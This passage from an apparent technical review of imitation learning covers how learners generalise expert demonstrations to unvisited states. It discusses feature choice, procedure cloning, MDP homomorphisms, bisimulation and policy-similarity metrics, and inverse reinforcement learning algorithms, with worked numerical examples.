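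He and colleagues then built a lookup table over learned features. When the cup started in a recorded position, the table completed the task every time, as did the diffusion policy. A lookup table over raw pixels succeeded 63.3% of the time. This was a single task with few demonstrations, and He and colleagues think that much larger datasets might produce real generalisation. A lookup table also makes it easy to detect when no recorded state is close enough to the current one, whereas an ordinary classifier returns an action for any input.

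### When the features are enough

For classification to give the right action in unvisited states, the expert's action must be a function of the features, meaning that the expert always takes the same action in states with the same features. The demonstrations must also be enough to identify that function among those the classifier can learn. Suppose the expert brakes whenever the wall is closer than some fixed distance, and the demonstrations show braking at 8 metres and driving on at 20. The action is then a function of distance, but every threshold between 8 and 20 metres fits the demonstrations, so the right action at 14 metres is unknown. A recording of the expert driving on at 12 metres would show that driving on is also right at 14.

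Now suppose the expert also considers speed, but distance is the only feature. At 15 metres from the wall, the expert is going fast in 30% of visits and brakes. In the other 70% the expert is going slowly and drives on. The best fixed rule is always to drive on, which is wrong in 30% of visits. Braking at random 30% of the time is worse, because it is wrong in 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of visits. More demonstrations only make the estimate of 30% more precise. In general, no rule that uses only the features φ can have an error rate below

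E[1 − max over a of P(a | φ(s))],

where P(a | φ(s)) is how often the expert takes action a in states with those features. The average covers the states that the expert visits. The figure of 30% also understates the harm, since every one of these errors is a failure to brake at high speed. Once the designer adds speed to the list, the minimum error falls to zero.

Adding more features eventually leads to the opposite failure, where no two states are alike. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of state, while ten demonstrations of 20 steps supply 200 examples. Hahn and Zoubir point out this weakness in a design that gives each combination of features its own policy. Measuring one feature wrongly moves a state into a new group, and the learner may have very little data to estimate that group's policy from.

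Boularias gives an example from a related problem, learning a reward for driving on the right. If each feature combines a lane with a direction, a demonstration of eastbound driving activates only "south lane, heading east". When the car drives west, the correct feature is "north lane, heading west", which never occurred in the demonstration, so the demonstration provides no evidence for rewarding it. Boularias solves this by using features that predict what the car would meet after a given action, such as grass after a right turn.

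A designer can usually tell the two failures apart. When the features are too coarse, identical inputs have different labels, so errors remain even on the training examples. When they are too fine, the classifier fits its training examples perfectly and fails on new states.

### Two corridors

Boularias's objection to immediate features applies even when the features are well chosen. The right action depends on what will follow, and places that look alike can lead to different outcomes. For example, a robot might reach a junction of two corridors with the same width, lighting and bend after five metres, where only one leads out of the building. An expert who knows the building turns left here, and turns right at another junction that looks exactly the same. No classifier can choose correctly at both junctions from the view alone.

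Adding the robot's coordinates to the features removes the aliasing, because they identify the junction. They don't help at a junction missing from the demonstrations. A complete floor plan would provide enough information at every junction, but it would make similarity harder to judge. Blocking one square deep inside a corridor can reverse the right choice while leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. A nearest-neighbour method that counts matching squares would treat the two plans as almost identical and copy the wrong turn.

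Another approach is to change what the expert can see. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) used two video games with randomly generated levels to compare ordinary demonstrations with demonstrations by experts who saw only part of the screen. The recordings kept the full screen in both cases. Policies cloned from the partly blindfolded experts did better on unseen levels, probably because an expert who can't see where a corridor leads has to explore, and a way of exploring depends less on the particular layout than a shortest path does.

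### Are direct methods limited to reactive policies?

Boularias's claim that direct imitation can learn only reactive policies is wrong as a limit on what a classifier can represent. Piot and colleagues restate the standard result that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state. To see why, let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

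Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Everything that may happen later affects this calculation, but the result is a single number for each present state and action. Choosing the action with the highest number is optimal, and a table with one entry per state can store that choice. So can a rich enough classifier, if it receives the whole state. Inverse reinforcement learning usually ends with a policy of the same form.

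The result assumes that the state is fully observed. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, so a classifier may need earlier images as well. The result also concerns optimal policies, while a human expert may choose between two equally good routes out of habit.

The objection is sound if it is about how many demonstrations a classifier needs. Suppose both corridors lead out, each through ten doors, and each closed door slows the expert down. The expert takes the corridor with fewer closed doors, or the left one if they are equal. Which of the 20 doors are closed fully determines the action, but there are 1,048,576 combinations of open and closed doors. After 250 demonstrations, a learner that treats each combination separately has learned the right action for at most about 0.02% of them.

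Another learner might assume that each closed door counts for the left corridor, against it or not at all, and that the total decides whether to take it. There are 3 to the power of 20 such rules, about 3.5 billion, and the expert's is one of them. By the counting argument behind Foster and colleagues' bound, 250 demonstrations are enough to be 95% sure that every rule that matches them all is wrong at no more than 10% of similar junctions. The two learners differ only in what they assume about how combinations of features resemble each other.

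Piot and colleagues provide experimental evidence for this version of the objection. In an earlier comparison, they had found that classifiers do well when rewards are frequent, and that inverse reinforcement learning does better when rewards are rare and the order of events matters more. They then added a penalty to the large-margin classifier, proportional to the average over recorded transitions of

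|q(s, a) − γ max over a′ of q(s′, a′)|.

Rearranging the equation for Q shows that the quantity inside the bars estimates the reward that the scores imply. The penalty therefore favours scores that a few rewarded states could explain. It also connects the scores of successive states, which an ordinary classifier treats as unrelated examples.

On a simulated three-lane highway with five expert drives, the classifier with the penalty outperformed the plain one. Piot and colleagues then added 100 ten-step runs of random driving, which showed how the traffic and the car behaved but contained no expert actions. The penalty's advantage became much larger, even though both classifiers used the same inputs and the same kind of decision trees. The additional gain came from information about which states follow which. Methods such as MDP homomorphisms and bisimulation use the same kind of information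 to define similarity between states.

### Copying the expert's search as well as its choice

When the expert is a planning program, it works out the consequences of each action before choosing one, but behaviour cloning trains a network to predict only the chosen action. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) proposed *procedure cloning*, which trains the network to predict the intermediate steps of the expert's computation in order, and then the resulting action.

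Their simplest test was a maze on a grid. The input showed the walls, the goal and the agent's position, so it hid nothing relevant. The expert used *breadth-first search*, which works as follows:

1. Starting from the agent's cell, mark each open neighbouring cell with the move that reaches it.
2. Do the same from the newly marked cells, and continue until the search reaches the goal.
3. Trace the path back from the goal to the agent's cell to find the first move.

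Yang and colleagues saved a copy of the grid of marks after each step of the search and trained a convolutional network to predict each copy from the previous one. In a new maze, the network runs instead of the search program, taking each prediction as its next input until the traced path reaches the agent's cell. The agent then makes the move marked there.

Yang and colleagues trained on between 5 and 40 mazes, with one expert run in each, and tested on ten new mazes. They report 100% success for procedure cloning. Behaviour cloning had a success rate close to 100% on the training mazes but never reached the goal in the new 32 by 32 mazes. Its network could therefore represent the right actions, but what it learned didn't generalise to new wall layouts.

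The grids of marks also gave procedure cloning far more training data per demonstration, which might have explained the result. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning network to predict the marks as a side task, without using them to choose the action. This helped in 16 by 16 mazes but not in larger ones. Random shifts, crops and zooms of the training images had the same limited effect. A *value iteration network*, which has a planning calculation built into its structure, also failed on new mazes. Its inventors had trained it on 5,000 mazes with seven runs each, so 40 mazes may have been too few.

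The result fits the objection about the number of demonstrations better than the one about reactive policies, because a procedure-cloned policy, like a behaviour-cloned one, takes only the current state as input. It probably succeeds because each step of the search is simple and works the same way in every maze, since whether a cell is marked depends on the cells next to it. The network had five layers of 3 by 3 filters, so its prediction for a cell depends on at most an 11 by 11 block around it. These local features are enough for each step, and repeating the steps carries information across the maze.

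In other tasks, Yang and colleagues could record less of the computation. In one, a scripted expert controlled two robot arms that swept particles into bowls, and they recorded only one intermediate step, the point the arms were heading for. With 1,000 demonstrations, procedure cloning scored 83.9%, against 78.2% for the best earlier method. In a set of small video games, the expert ran 500 simulated continuations before each move. The network learned to predict an image of the game 15 steps ahead and then the moves leading to it, in reverse order. It outscored behaviour cloning in every game, including versions where the game sometimes repeated the previous action.

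Procedure cloning is slower to run than behaviour cloning because it has to predict every intermediate step. The designer also has to decide how to encode the computation, which may take trial and error.

### Later work on copying procedures

Yang and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, for the video games. Other researchers have since trained transformers on search and planning procedures. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained a small transformer to carry out single steps of a planning procedure. An ordinary program stores the unfinished steps and gives the network only the one it needs next. With depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, the system failed in one of 450 searches in new mazes. These were the same sizes as the training mazes, up to 31 by 31 cells, and Futuhi and Sturtevant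 leave larger ones to future work.

The demonstrations must still contain enough information to determine the procedure. In a task of rearranging stacked blocks, 100 training problems for each number of blocks gave a perfect score in the reported tests. With only five problems for each number, success fell from 94% for six blocks to zero for 40. In another task, the network had to sort a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part of it. Futuhi and Sturtevant tested all 40,320 orders of eight pancakes, and the only error was on the stack that was already sorted. The training problems included no sorted stacks, so the network flipped the smallest pancake twice before stopping.

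*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) reports that transformers trained by behaviour cloning can approximate several search algorithms and generalise somewhat to problems harder than those in training.

A network that does better after training on a procedure has not necessarily learned the procedure. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths through 30 by 30 mazes. Before each solution, the training text listed the steps that the search algorithm A-star took to find it. The networks did much better than ones trained on solutions alone, but they often gave a correct path after an invalid search. When the researchers swapped the search records between mazes, so that the records were unrelated to the problem, the networks did about as well as before, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

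This result may differ from Yang and colleagues' because of the design. Their maze network chooses its action from the last grid it predicts, so a wrong search will usually lead to a wrong move. A transformer that writes out a search and then a path can still look back at the original maze and ignore the search. The transformer may also need far more data. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained one on 500,000 mazes with records of A-star searches, and it solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes.

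Other researchers train robots on reasoning in words rather than on the steps of a search. *$R^3$* (2026) records the data collector's reasoning in robot tasks and compares it with explanations that a language model writes afterwards. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested which kinds of written reasoning help a robot. The policy succeeded in 19.0% of simulated tasks without written reasoning. Adding a description of the next movement raised this rate by 4.1 percentage points, and adding the gripper's path through the image raised it by 4.8. Adding only a statement of the goal lowered it by 1.2 points, while adding all the kinds together raised it by 8.2.

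Errors also compound in written reasoning, because a mistake in the text can lead to a wrong action. The paper's final system therefore trains on reasoning but acts without writing it out. Yang and colleagues found the reverse in large mazes, where predicting the search helped only if the action depended on it. The results may differ because search in a maze computes the right move, whereas a sentence about a robot's movement mostly describes that movement.

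A learner can also try to reconstruct the procedure from the expert's actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) searches for a program that matches the recorded actions of a stronger model, then uses that program to guide a weaker one. On a set of tasks called Telecom, the weaker model scored 47.4% by itself, 68.4% with a simple handwritten program, 75.4% with a program that another language model had improved without the recordings, and 94.4% with the program built from the recordings. On a second set, Retail, using the recordings raised the score only from 77.2% to 82.5%.

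## Judging states similar by what follows from them

A learner that knows the dynamics can work out where each action leads from any state, visited or not, even when the expert is a human driver who leaves no record of a search for a network to copy. It can then treat two states as similar if the same actions have corresponding results in both, even if the states look different. The main difficulty is that most definitions of this kind of similarity use reward, which demonstrations don't contain.

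### Mappings that preserve the dynamics

An *MDP homomorphism* is a function f that maps each state of one MDP to a state of another, usually smaller one, while preserving the dynamics. Boularias gives a condition equivalent to

P′(x | f(s), a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), where the sum runs over all states s′ with f(s′) = x.

P contains the transition probabilities of the original MDP, and P′ contains those of the smaller one. The equation must hold for every state s, every action a and every state x of the smaller MDP, and at least one original state must map to each x.

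Boularias's example has four states and one action. State s₀ always leads to s₁, which leads to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.5 each. Each of s₂ and s₃ leads only back to itself. The mapping merges s₂ and s₃ into a single state, and the probability of moving there from s₁ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Merging s₁ with s₂ instead would violate the equation, because s₁ leads to s₃ with probability 0.5 and s₂ never does.

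The full definition also requires s and f(s) to give the same reward for each action. The best action in f(s) is then also the best action in s. Preserving the dynamics alone does not guarantee this, because f could send every state to a single state that always leads back to itself. The equation would then hold for any MDP, and all states would count as similar.

Finding a homomorphism is an NP-complete problem, according to Boularias, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Two real tasks also rarely match exactly. Sorg and Singh (2009), in *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, dealt with both problems by mapping each state s to a probability distribution over the states of the other MDP. If f(s, x) is the probability that s maps to x, the condition on the dynamics becomes

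Σ f(s, x) P′(x′ | x, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′, x′),

where the first sum runs over x and the second over s′. The left side maps the state first and then takes the action, while the right side takes the action first and then maps the result. Because f can vary continuously, a standard optimisation program can find a solution, if one exists, in time polynomial in the sizes of the two MDPs.

In one of Sorg and Singh's examples, the agent has already solved an MDP. In one of its states, one action always reaches the goal and the other never does. In a second state, both actions reach the goal half the time. A new MDP has a state where one action reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. No hard homomorphism exists, but a mixture of 60% of the first state and 40% of the second matches the new state exactly, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

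A mixture can also overestimate a state's value. Suppose a new junction maps half to a junction where the exit is on the left and half to one where it is on the right, and finding the exit is worth 10 points. At each known junction the agent knows which way to go and gets all 10 points. Averaging these values gives the new junction a value of 10, but an agent there has to guess and gets 5 on average. Sorg and Singh proved that such errors occur only when a state maps to states with different best actions, and that the transferred value is never too low. They also bounded the overestimate, but the bound is loose. If every state maps to its most likely counterpart with probability 0.9 and γ is 0.99, the bound allows an error of ten times the spread of values among the states in the mixture.

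They still expected soft mappings to work well in practice, because states with similar dynamics probably tend to have the same best action. Boularias and Chaib-draa's method also relies on this expectation.

### From unvisited states to visited ones

Sorg and Singh transferred values from a solved task to a new one. Boularias used the same mapping within a single task, to transfer the expert's actions from visited to unvisited states. The first version of the method covers the whole state space at once. It builds a restricted MDP from the visited states alone, in which any move to an unvisited state has no effect. It then looks for the soft mapping from the full MDP to the restricted one that comes closest to satisfying the equation. The probability of each action in an unvisited state is the average of the expert's probabilities for that action in the visited states, weighted by f.

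This version takes too much computation for large problems, because it needs a separate variable for every pair of a state and a visited state. With ten demonstrations on the larger racetrack, there are up to 5,900 × 200 = 1.18 million variables. The equation must hold for each pair and each of the five actions, which gives up to 5.9 million equations. The restricted MDP also distorts the track. If the expert never steered left at some point on an open stretch, steering left has no effect there, as if a wall stood in the way.

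Boularias and Chaib-Draa therefore compared small neighbourhoods. The algorithm first estimates the expert's policy in each visited state from how often the expert took each action there. For each unvisited state s, it then proceeds as follows:

1. Build a small MDP from the states that the learner can reach from s within d steps. A move that would leave this neighbourhood has no effect.
2. List the visited states that the learner can reach from s within t steps, starting with t = 1.
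3. Build the same kind of neighbourhood around each visited state s′ on the list, and find the best soft mapping from the neighbourhood of s to that of s′.
4. If the error of this mapping is at most a threshold ε, count s′ as similar to s and let it vote. Its vote for each action is the probability that the expert takes that action in s′.
5. If at least one state has voted, give each action a probability equal to its share of the votes. Otherwise increase t by one and return to step 2.
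6. If increasing t adds no new states and none has voted, give all actions the same probability.

Suppose three visited states are similar to s. The expert always brakes in two of them, and in the third it brakes half the time and otherwise drives on. Braking gets 2.5 votes out of 3, so the learner brakes with probability 0.83.

Step 3 is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. It minimises e subject to

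|Σ P(sⱼ | sᵢ, a) f(sⱼ, sₖ) − Σ f(sᵢ, sⱼ) P′(sₖ | sⱼ, a)| ≤ e

for every action a, every state sᵢ near s and every state sₖ near s′. The first sum runs over the states near s, and the second over the states near s′. The values of f must be non-negative, and the values for each sᵢ must add up to 1.

For example, a robot in a narrow corridor can move one cell left or right, a move into a wall has no effect, and d is 1. The program compares an unvisited cell in the open, which has a neighbourhood of three cells, with a visited cell against the right-hand wall, which has a neighbourhood of only two. Near the wall, moving right always ends in the wall cell and moving left always ends in the cell beside it. In the open, the robot can reach the middle cell by either move. The middle cell would therefore have to map to the wall cell to preserve moves to the right, and to the cell beside it to preserve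 moves to the left. The best compromise is to map it half to each, which gives an error of 0.5, so the open cell and the wall cell are not similar for any ε below 0.5. Two cells in the open match exactly, as do two cells against a right-hand wall.

### What a neighbourhood leaves out

The comparison cannot detect a goal more than d steps away. If the corridor has an exit at each end and the expert always walks to the nearer one, the right action differs between the two halves, but all the cells in the middle match each other. The algorithm may still choose well there because it consults the closest visited states first, and these are usually in the same half. In such cases it works much like a nearest-neighbour method that measures distance in steps.

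A larger d would include distant goals in the comparison but require much more computation. On an open grid, a robot can reach 5 cells within one step, counting its own, and 841 within 20 steps. The linear program for one pair of states then grows from 25 variables to about 707,000. Including the exit would still not be enough, because the program doesn't use reward, and an exit and a trap that both end the run have identical dynamics.

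Leaving out the reward causes another problem. Boularias's linear program doesn't require s to map to s′. If the neighbourhood of s′ contains a state that no action leaves, the program can map everything near s to that state with zero error. The visited state s′ then counts as similar to every state in the MDP. Cutting the neighbourhood off at d steps can create such states, because any action that would lead outside leaves the state unchanged. The robot in the corridor can always step back inside, but a moving car usually can't, so these false matches may be common on the racetrack. Where they occur, the method copies from the visited states that the car can reach soonest, which may still be a reasonable rule. Requiring f(s, s′) = 1 would remove most of the false matches, and so would Sorg and Singh's condition on rewards, if the learner knew the rewards.

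The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities around every state it compares, including states the expert never visited. A simulator can provide them, but a learner on a real road would have to estimate them from other driving. The threshold ε allows for some estimation error. Boularias and Chaib-draa presented the same kind of transfer again in *Apprenticeship Learning with Few Examples* (2013), as one way to learn when demonstrations are scarce.

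### A distance between states

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) defined a distance between states instead of using a threshold to divide them into similar and dissimilar. The distance builds on *bisimulation*, an idea from the theory of concurrent computer programs. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This definition is circular, but one can find the groups by starting with all states in a single group and splitting groups until no two states in the same group differ in these respects.

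Bisimulation is as brittle as a hard homomorphism. If one state leads to a prize with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, they are not bisimilar, even though the difference may be only an estimation error. The *bisimulation metric* gives such states a small distance:

d(s, s′) = max over a of [c_R |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T K_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a))].

The constants c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to at most 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. K_d is the *Kantorovich distance* between the two distributions over next states. If we picture each distribution as piles of sand on the states, K_d is the least work needed to rearrange one set of piles into the other, where the work of moving sand from u to v is the amount moved times d(u, v).

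The distance d appears on both sides because two states are close only if the states that follow them are close. The computation starts with a distance of zero between all states, substitutes it into the right side to get a new distance, and repeats. The distances rise towards the solution, and after n rounds the error is at most c_T^n.

In a simple example, states s and t each have a single action, which earns nothing immediately. The action leads to a prize state with probability 0.5 from s and 0.6 from t, and otherwise to a dead end. The prize state earns 1 point at every step forever, and the dead end earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, the distance between the prize state and the dead end is 1. Turning the next-state distribution of s into that of t means moving 0.1 of the probability from the dead end to the prize state, so d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09.

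As long as c_T is at least γ, Ferns and colleagues proved that the distance limits the difference in optimal value:

c_R |V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′),

where V* is the value under the best policy. In the example, the values are 4.5 and 5.4. The difference of 0.9 times c_R is 0.09, so the bound is exact.

Computing the metric takes even more work than solving Boularias's global program. Each round requires computing a Kantorovich distance for every pair of states and every action, or about 87 million distances on the racetrack. With c_T = 0.99, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 459 rounds. Later researchers have estimated the metric from samples and trained neural networks to approximate it.

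### Using the distance to classify states

Melo and Lopes (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics*, used metrics of this kind for imitation. They assumed that the expert's policy is optimal for some MDP, and built the structure of that MDP into a classifier through a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two states as a number. A simple kernel classifier chooses the action with the most total weight in the demonstrations. Each recorded state s′ adds weight to the action the expert took there, such as exp(−d(s, s′)/σ), where s is the new state, d is the metric and the constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The demonstrations are still separate labelled examples, as in behaviour cloning, but their weights now depend on what follows each state. They found that this generalises better than classifiers that ignore the structure of the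 MDP.

Most of the computation happens before the learner acts, because choosing an action only requires comparing the current state with the recorded ones. However, the learner must know the dynamics to compute the metric.

Computing these distances also requires a reward, because comparing states by their dynamics alone would make every distance zero. The calculation starts with all distances at zero, so without a reward term they remain zero after the first round and every later one. Every recorded state would then have the same weight everywhere, and the classifier would always return the most common action in the demonstrations, just as it would if every state were mapped to a single one. A learner must therefore infer the reward or find something else that tells states apart.

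Many kernel methods require a valid kernel, one whose similarities behave like inner products of vectors, and not every distance gives one. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) avoids this difficulty by constructing the metric from a valid kernel. The resulting metric still bounds differences in value, and ordinary vectors with finitely many entries can reproduce its distances with little distortion. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) defines a kernel between pairs of states and actions, and uses it to estimate the value of a given policy from recordings of other policies rather than to imitate an expert.

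### Equal value, different action

Imitation requires choosing the right action, but two states can have the same value and different best actions. An expert who knows the building does equally well at a junction with the exit on the left and at one with the exit on the right, but copying the action from one junction to the other leads to a dead end. The bound on values therefore isn't enough to justify copying an action.

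The bisimulation metric itself gives a stronger guarantee because it compares the results of each action separately. The proof of the bound also holds for each action, so the expected reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards differs between the two states by at most d/c_R. If the learner copies the best action from a state at distance d and then acts optimally, it loses at most 2d/c_R. In the earlier example, where the distance is 0.09 and the highest possible value is 10, the loss could be as much as 1.8. The two junctions are far apart under this metric because turning left leads to the exit in one and to a dead end in the other.

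This strictness prevents bad copying but wastes demonstrations. The two junctions are mirror images, and a learner that recognised this could use a demonstration at one to act correctly at the other. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, allowed different actions to correspond. Under their *lax bisimulation*, two states are equivalent if every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same reward and equivalent results. To turn this into a distance, they match each action in either state to its closest counterpart in the other and take the worst match.

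Taylor and colleagues illustrated lax bisimulation with a cross-shaped world that has a rewarded centre and four arms of six states each. Going south from the tip of the northern arm is equivalent to going north from the tip of the southern arm. No two of the 25 states are equivalent under ordinary bisimulation, but lax bisimulation groups states at the same distance from the centre, which leaves seven groups. They proved that lax bisimulation corresponds exactly to homomorphisms that may relabel actions, and that the lax distance is never larger than the ordinary one and still bounds the difference in value.

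A learner that uses lax bisimulation has to translate actions as well as match states. If it copied "go south" unchanged from the northern arm to the southern one, it would walk away from the centre. With the translation, demonstrations in one arm would be enough for all four. Boularias's method doesn't translate actions, so a demonstration of braking before a wall in the north doesn't help it control a car heading for a wall in the east. To allow translation, the lax bisimulation distance has to compare every action in one state with every action in the other, which takes 25 comparisons on the racetrack instead of five. Computing this distance also still requires the reward.

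### Comparing the expert's future actions

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the reward from the distance and put the policy in its place. Their *policy similarity metric* is

d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ K_d*(P*(· | x), P*(· | y)),

where π* is the optimal policy, D measures how much its actions differ between the two states, and P* gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows π*. Two states are close if the best actions are similar now and remain similar in the states that follow. In imitation, the expert's policy can stand in for π*, so the demonstrations supply exactly the information that the reward term would otherwise have to provide.

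Agarwal and colleagues explain the advantage by comparing their metric with a version of the bisimulation metric that follows only the optimal policy. That version can be too strict, because it places two states with the same optimal actions far apart if one earns 1 point and the other 10. It can also be too permissive, because it places the left-exit and right-exit junctions at distance zero if both exits earn the same reward.

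One test task is a simple video game in which a block moves right and has to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. The position of the obstacle and the height of the floor vary. Suppose the block must jump after five more steps in one state and after seven in another, and otherwise only moves right. The optimal actions differ at those two steps, so the distance between the states is γ⁵ + γ⁷, or about 1.88 for γ = 0.99. If both states require the jump after the same number of steps, the distance between them is zero whatever the height of the floor. The metric thus captures how far the block is from the obstacle, which is the property that matters, without a designer naming it as a feature.

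For a learner that copies the action from the closest known state at every step, Agarwal and colleagues proved that

expected discounted disagreement with π* ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × d*(x, y),

where y is the starting state and x is the known state closest to it. Disagreement counts 1 for each step where the learner certainly chooses a different action from π*. If the distance is zero, the copied policy is optimal. The guarantee weakens quickly as the distance grows. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 199, while the disagreement can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.5. If the policies and dynamics are deterministic, the best actions from x and y must agree for at least the next 69 steps to achieve that.

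Another problem, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, is that computing the distance to a new state requires the optimal actions there, which the learner is trying to find. They therefore compute distances only between states of the training tasks, where they know the optimal policy or have a good approximation. In a deterministic task like the jumping game, the learner can compute these distances from two recorded runs, without the reward or a separate model of the dynamics.

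They then train a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that states at a small distance get similar lists. For each state in one run, the training procedure finds the closest state in another run and pulls the two lists together. It pushes the lists of other states apart, with a strength that depends on the similarity exp(−d*/β), where β is a constant. The network learns to imitate the optimal actions at the same time. In a new task, it chooses an action from the image alone.

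The method thus returns to classifying states by their present features, but trains those features to reflect what the expert will do later. This helps when the image contains the relevant information but the network might otherwise rely on something else, such as the height of the floor. It can't remove aliasing, because the network still receives only the image.

### Learning the dynamics from other recordings

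When nobody has written down a robot's dynamics, recordings that are too poor to imitate may still show what each action does. *TRAIL*, a 2021 paper by Yang, Levine and Nachum, trains a model of the dynamics on a large set of such recordings and uses it to describe actions by their effects. Behaviour cloning on a small set of expert demonstrations then predicts the expert's choice in terms of these effects, and a decoder trained on the larger set converts the prediction into a command. This reduces the number of expert demonstrations needed, but because *TRAIL* finds similarities between actions rather than states, it doesn't provide a distance from an unvisited state to a visited one. The learned model is also limited by its recordings. If they never show the car near the edge of the road, the model has no data on what steering does there.

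## Inferring the expert's reward and planning from it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the missing reward from the expert's behaviour. With both the reward and the dynamics, a learner can plan an action in every state, so it no longer has to decide which recorded state a new one resembles. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias and Chaib-Draa, 2010) describes IRL as an efficient way to generalise a demonstration, but also identifies a gap in how IRL algorithms use the recordings.

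### A reward made of features

IRL algorithms commonly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of immediate features:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + w_k f_k(s, a).

The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm looks for weights under which the expert does well. For a racing car, one feature might be 1 on reaching the finish line, another 1 at every step, and a third 1 at every step off the road. Suitable weights might be 200, −1 and −20. With these three weights, the learner can plan an action for each of the 5,900 states of the larger racetrack.

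A classifier could do almost nothing with the same features, because they have identical values on nearly all of the road. A planner can use them because it adds up their values over the steps that follow, which the dynamics determine. Boularias's objection to immediate features therefore doesn't apply when they describe the reward instead of the action.

The features must still include everything the expert cares about. If the expert steers around ice and no feature records ice, the planner will drive over it, however many demonstrations it has.

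### Feature frequencies

The *feature frequency* of a policy is how often it is expected to meet a feature over a run, with later steps discounted:

vᵢ(π) = E[fᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γfᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²fᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …].

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) gives the example of a maze with coloured cells, where the features are the amounts of red, green and blue in the current cell and γ is 0.75. If the demonstrations stay mostly in the green part of the maze, the frequencies of red, green and blue might be 0.5, 3 and 0.5.

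These frequencies determine the value of a policy. Value is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and each reward is a weighted sum of features. Exchanging the two sums gives

V(π) = w₁v₁(π) + w₂v₂(π) + … + w_k v_k(π).

In the racing example with γ = 0.99, suppose the expert finishes after 20 steps without leaving the road. The frequencies are 0.82 for finishing, 18.2 for steps and 0 for leaving the road, so the value is about 145. A learner that takes 25 steps and leaves the road once, at the eleventh step, has frequencies of 0.78, 22.2 and 0.90, and a value of about 115.

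If a learner matches the expert's frequency on every feature, its policy has the same value as the expert's, whatever weights the reward gives those features. The learner can therefore do as well as the expert without identifying the expert's reward. If the match is only approximate and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the two policies' values differ by no more than the largest difference in any one feature's frequency.

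### Three algorithms

*Maximum margin planning* (MMP), which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, applies the idea of a large-margin classifier to whole policies. It looks for weights under which the expert's value exceeds that of every other policy, by a margin that grows with the number of actions on which they differ. In Boularias and Chaib-Draa's account, it repeats three steps:

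1. Take the current weights, and add a bonus for every action that differs from the expert's.
2. Plan the best policy under this altered reward, and calculate its feature frequencies.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert meets more often than this policy does, lower the weight of each feature that the expert meets less often, and shrink all the weights slightly.

The cost function that these steps minimise is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum.

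*Linear programming apprenticeship learning* (LPAL), by Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), assumes that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The learner's value minus the expert's is then a weighted average of the differences vᵢ(π) − vᵢ(expert), so it is at least as large as the smallest difference. LPAL solves a linear program for the policy that makes the smallest difference as large as possible. The expert's policy achieves zero, so the solution is at least as good as the expert if the frequencies are right. But the designer must know which features are desirable. On the racetracks, LPAL's objective included increasing the frequency of features such as hitting obstacles.

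*Maximum entropy IRL*, by Ziebart and colleagues (2008), allows for an expert who doesn't always choose the best route. *Structured Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias, Krömer and Peters, 2012) describes it as choosing the most random behaviour that matches the expert's feature frequencies. With deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to e raised to its total reward. If one route earns 3 points and the only other earns 2, the model gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. The algorithm finds the reward weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

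| Method | What it looks for | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | Weights that put the expert ahead of every other policy by a margin | A reward |
| Linear programming apprenticeship learning | The policy with the best result on its worst feature | A policy |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Weights that make the demonstrations most probable | A reward and a randomised policy |

Whether a method returns a reward or a policy matters in unvisited states. LPAL calculates how often its policy takes each action in a state and divides by how often the policy visits that state. If the policy never visits the state, both numbers are zero and the policy's action there is undefined. A learner with a reward can still plan from that state.

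### Frequencies from a few trajectories

All three algorithms need the expert's feature frequencies. Calculating these exactly requires the expert's complete policy, including its actions in unvisited states, which is what the learner is trying to find. The usual way around this is to average over the M demonstrations:

v̂ᵢ = (1/M) × the sum of γᵗfᵢ(s_t, a_t) over all the steps of all the demonstrations.

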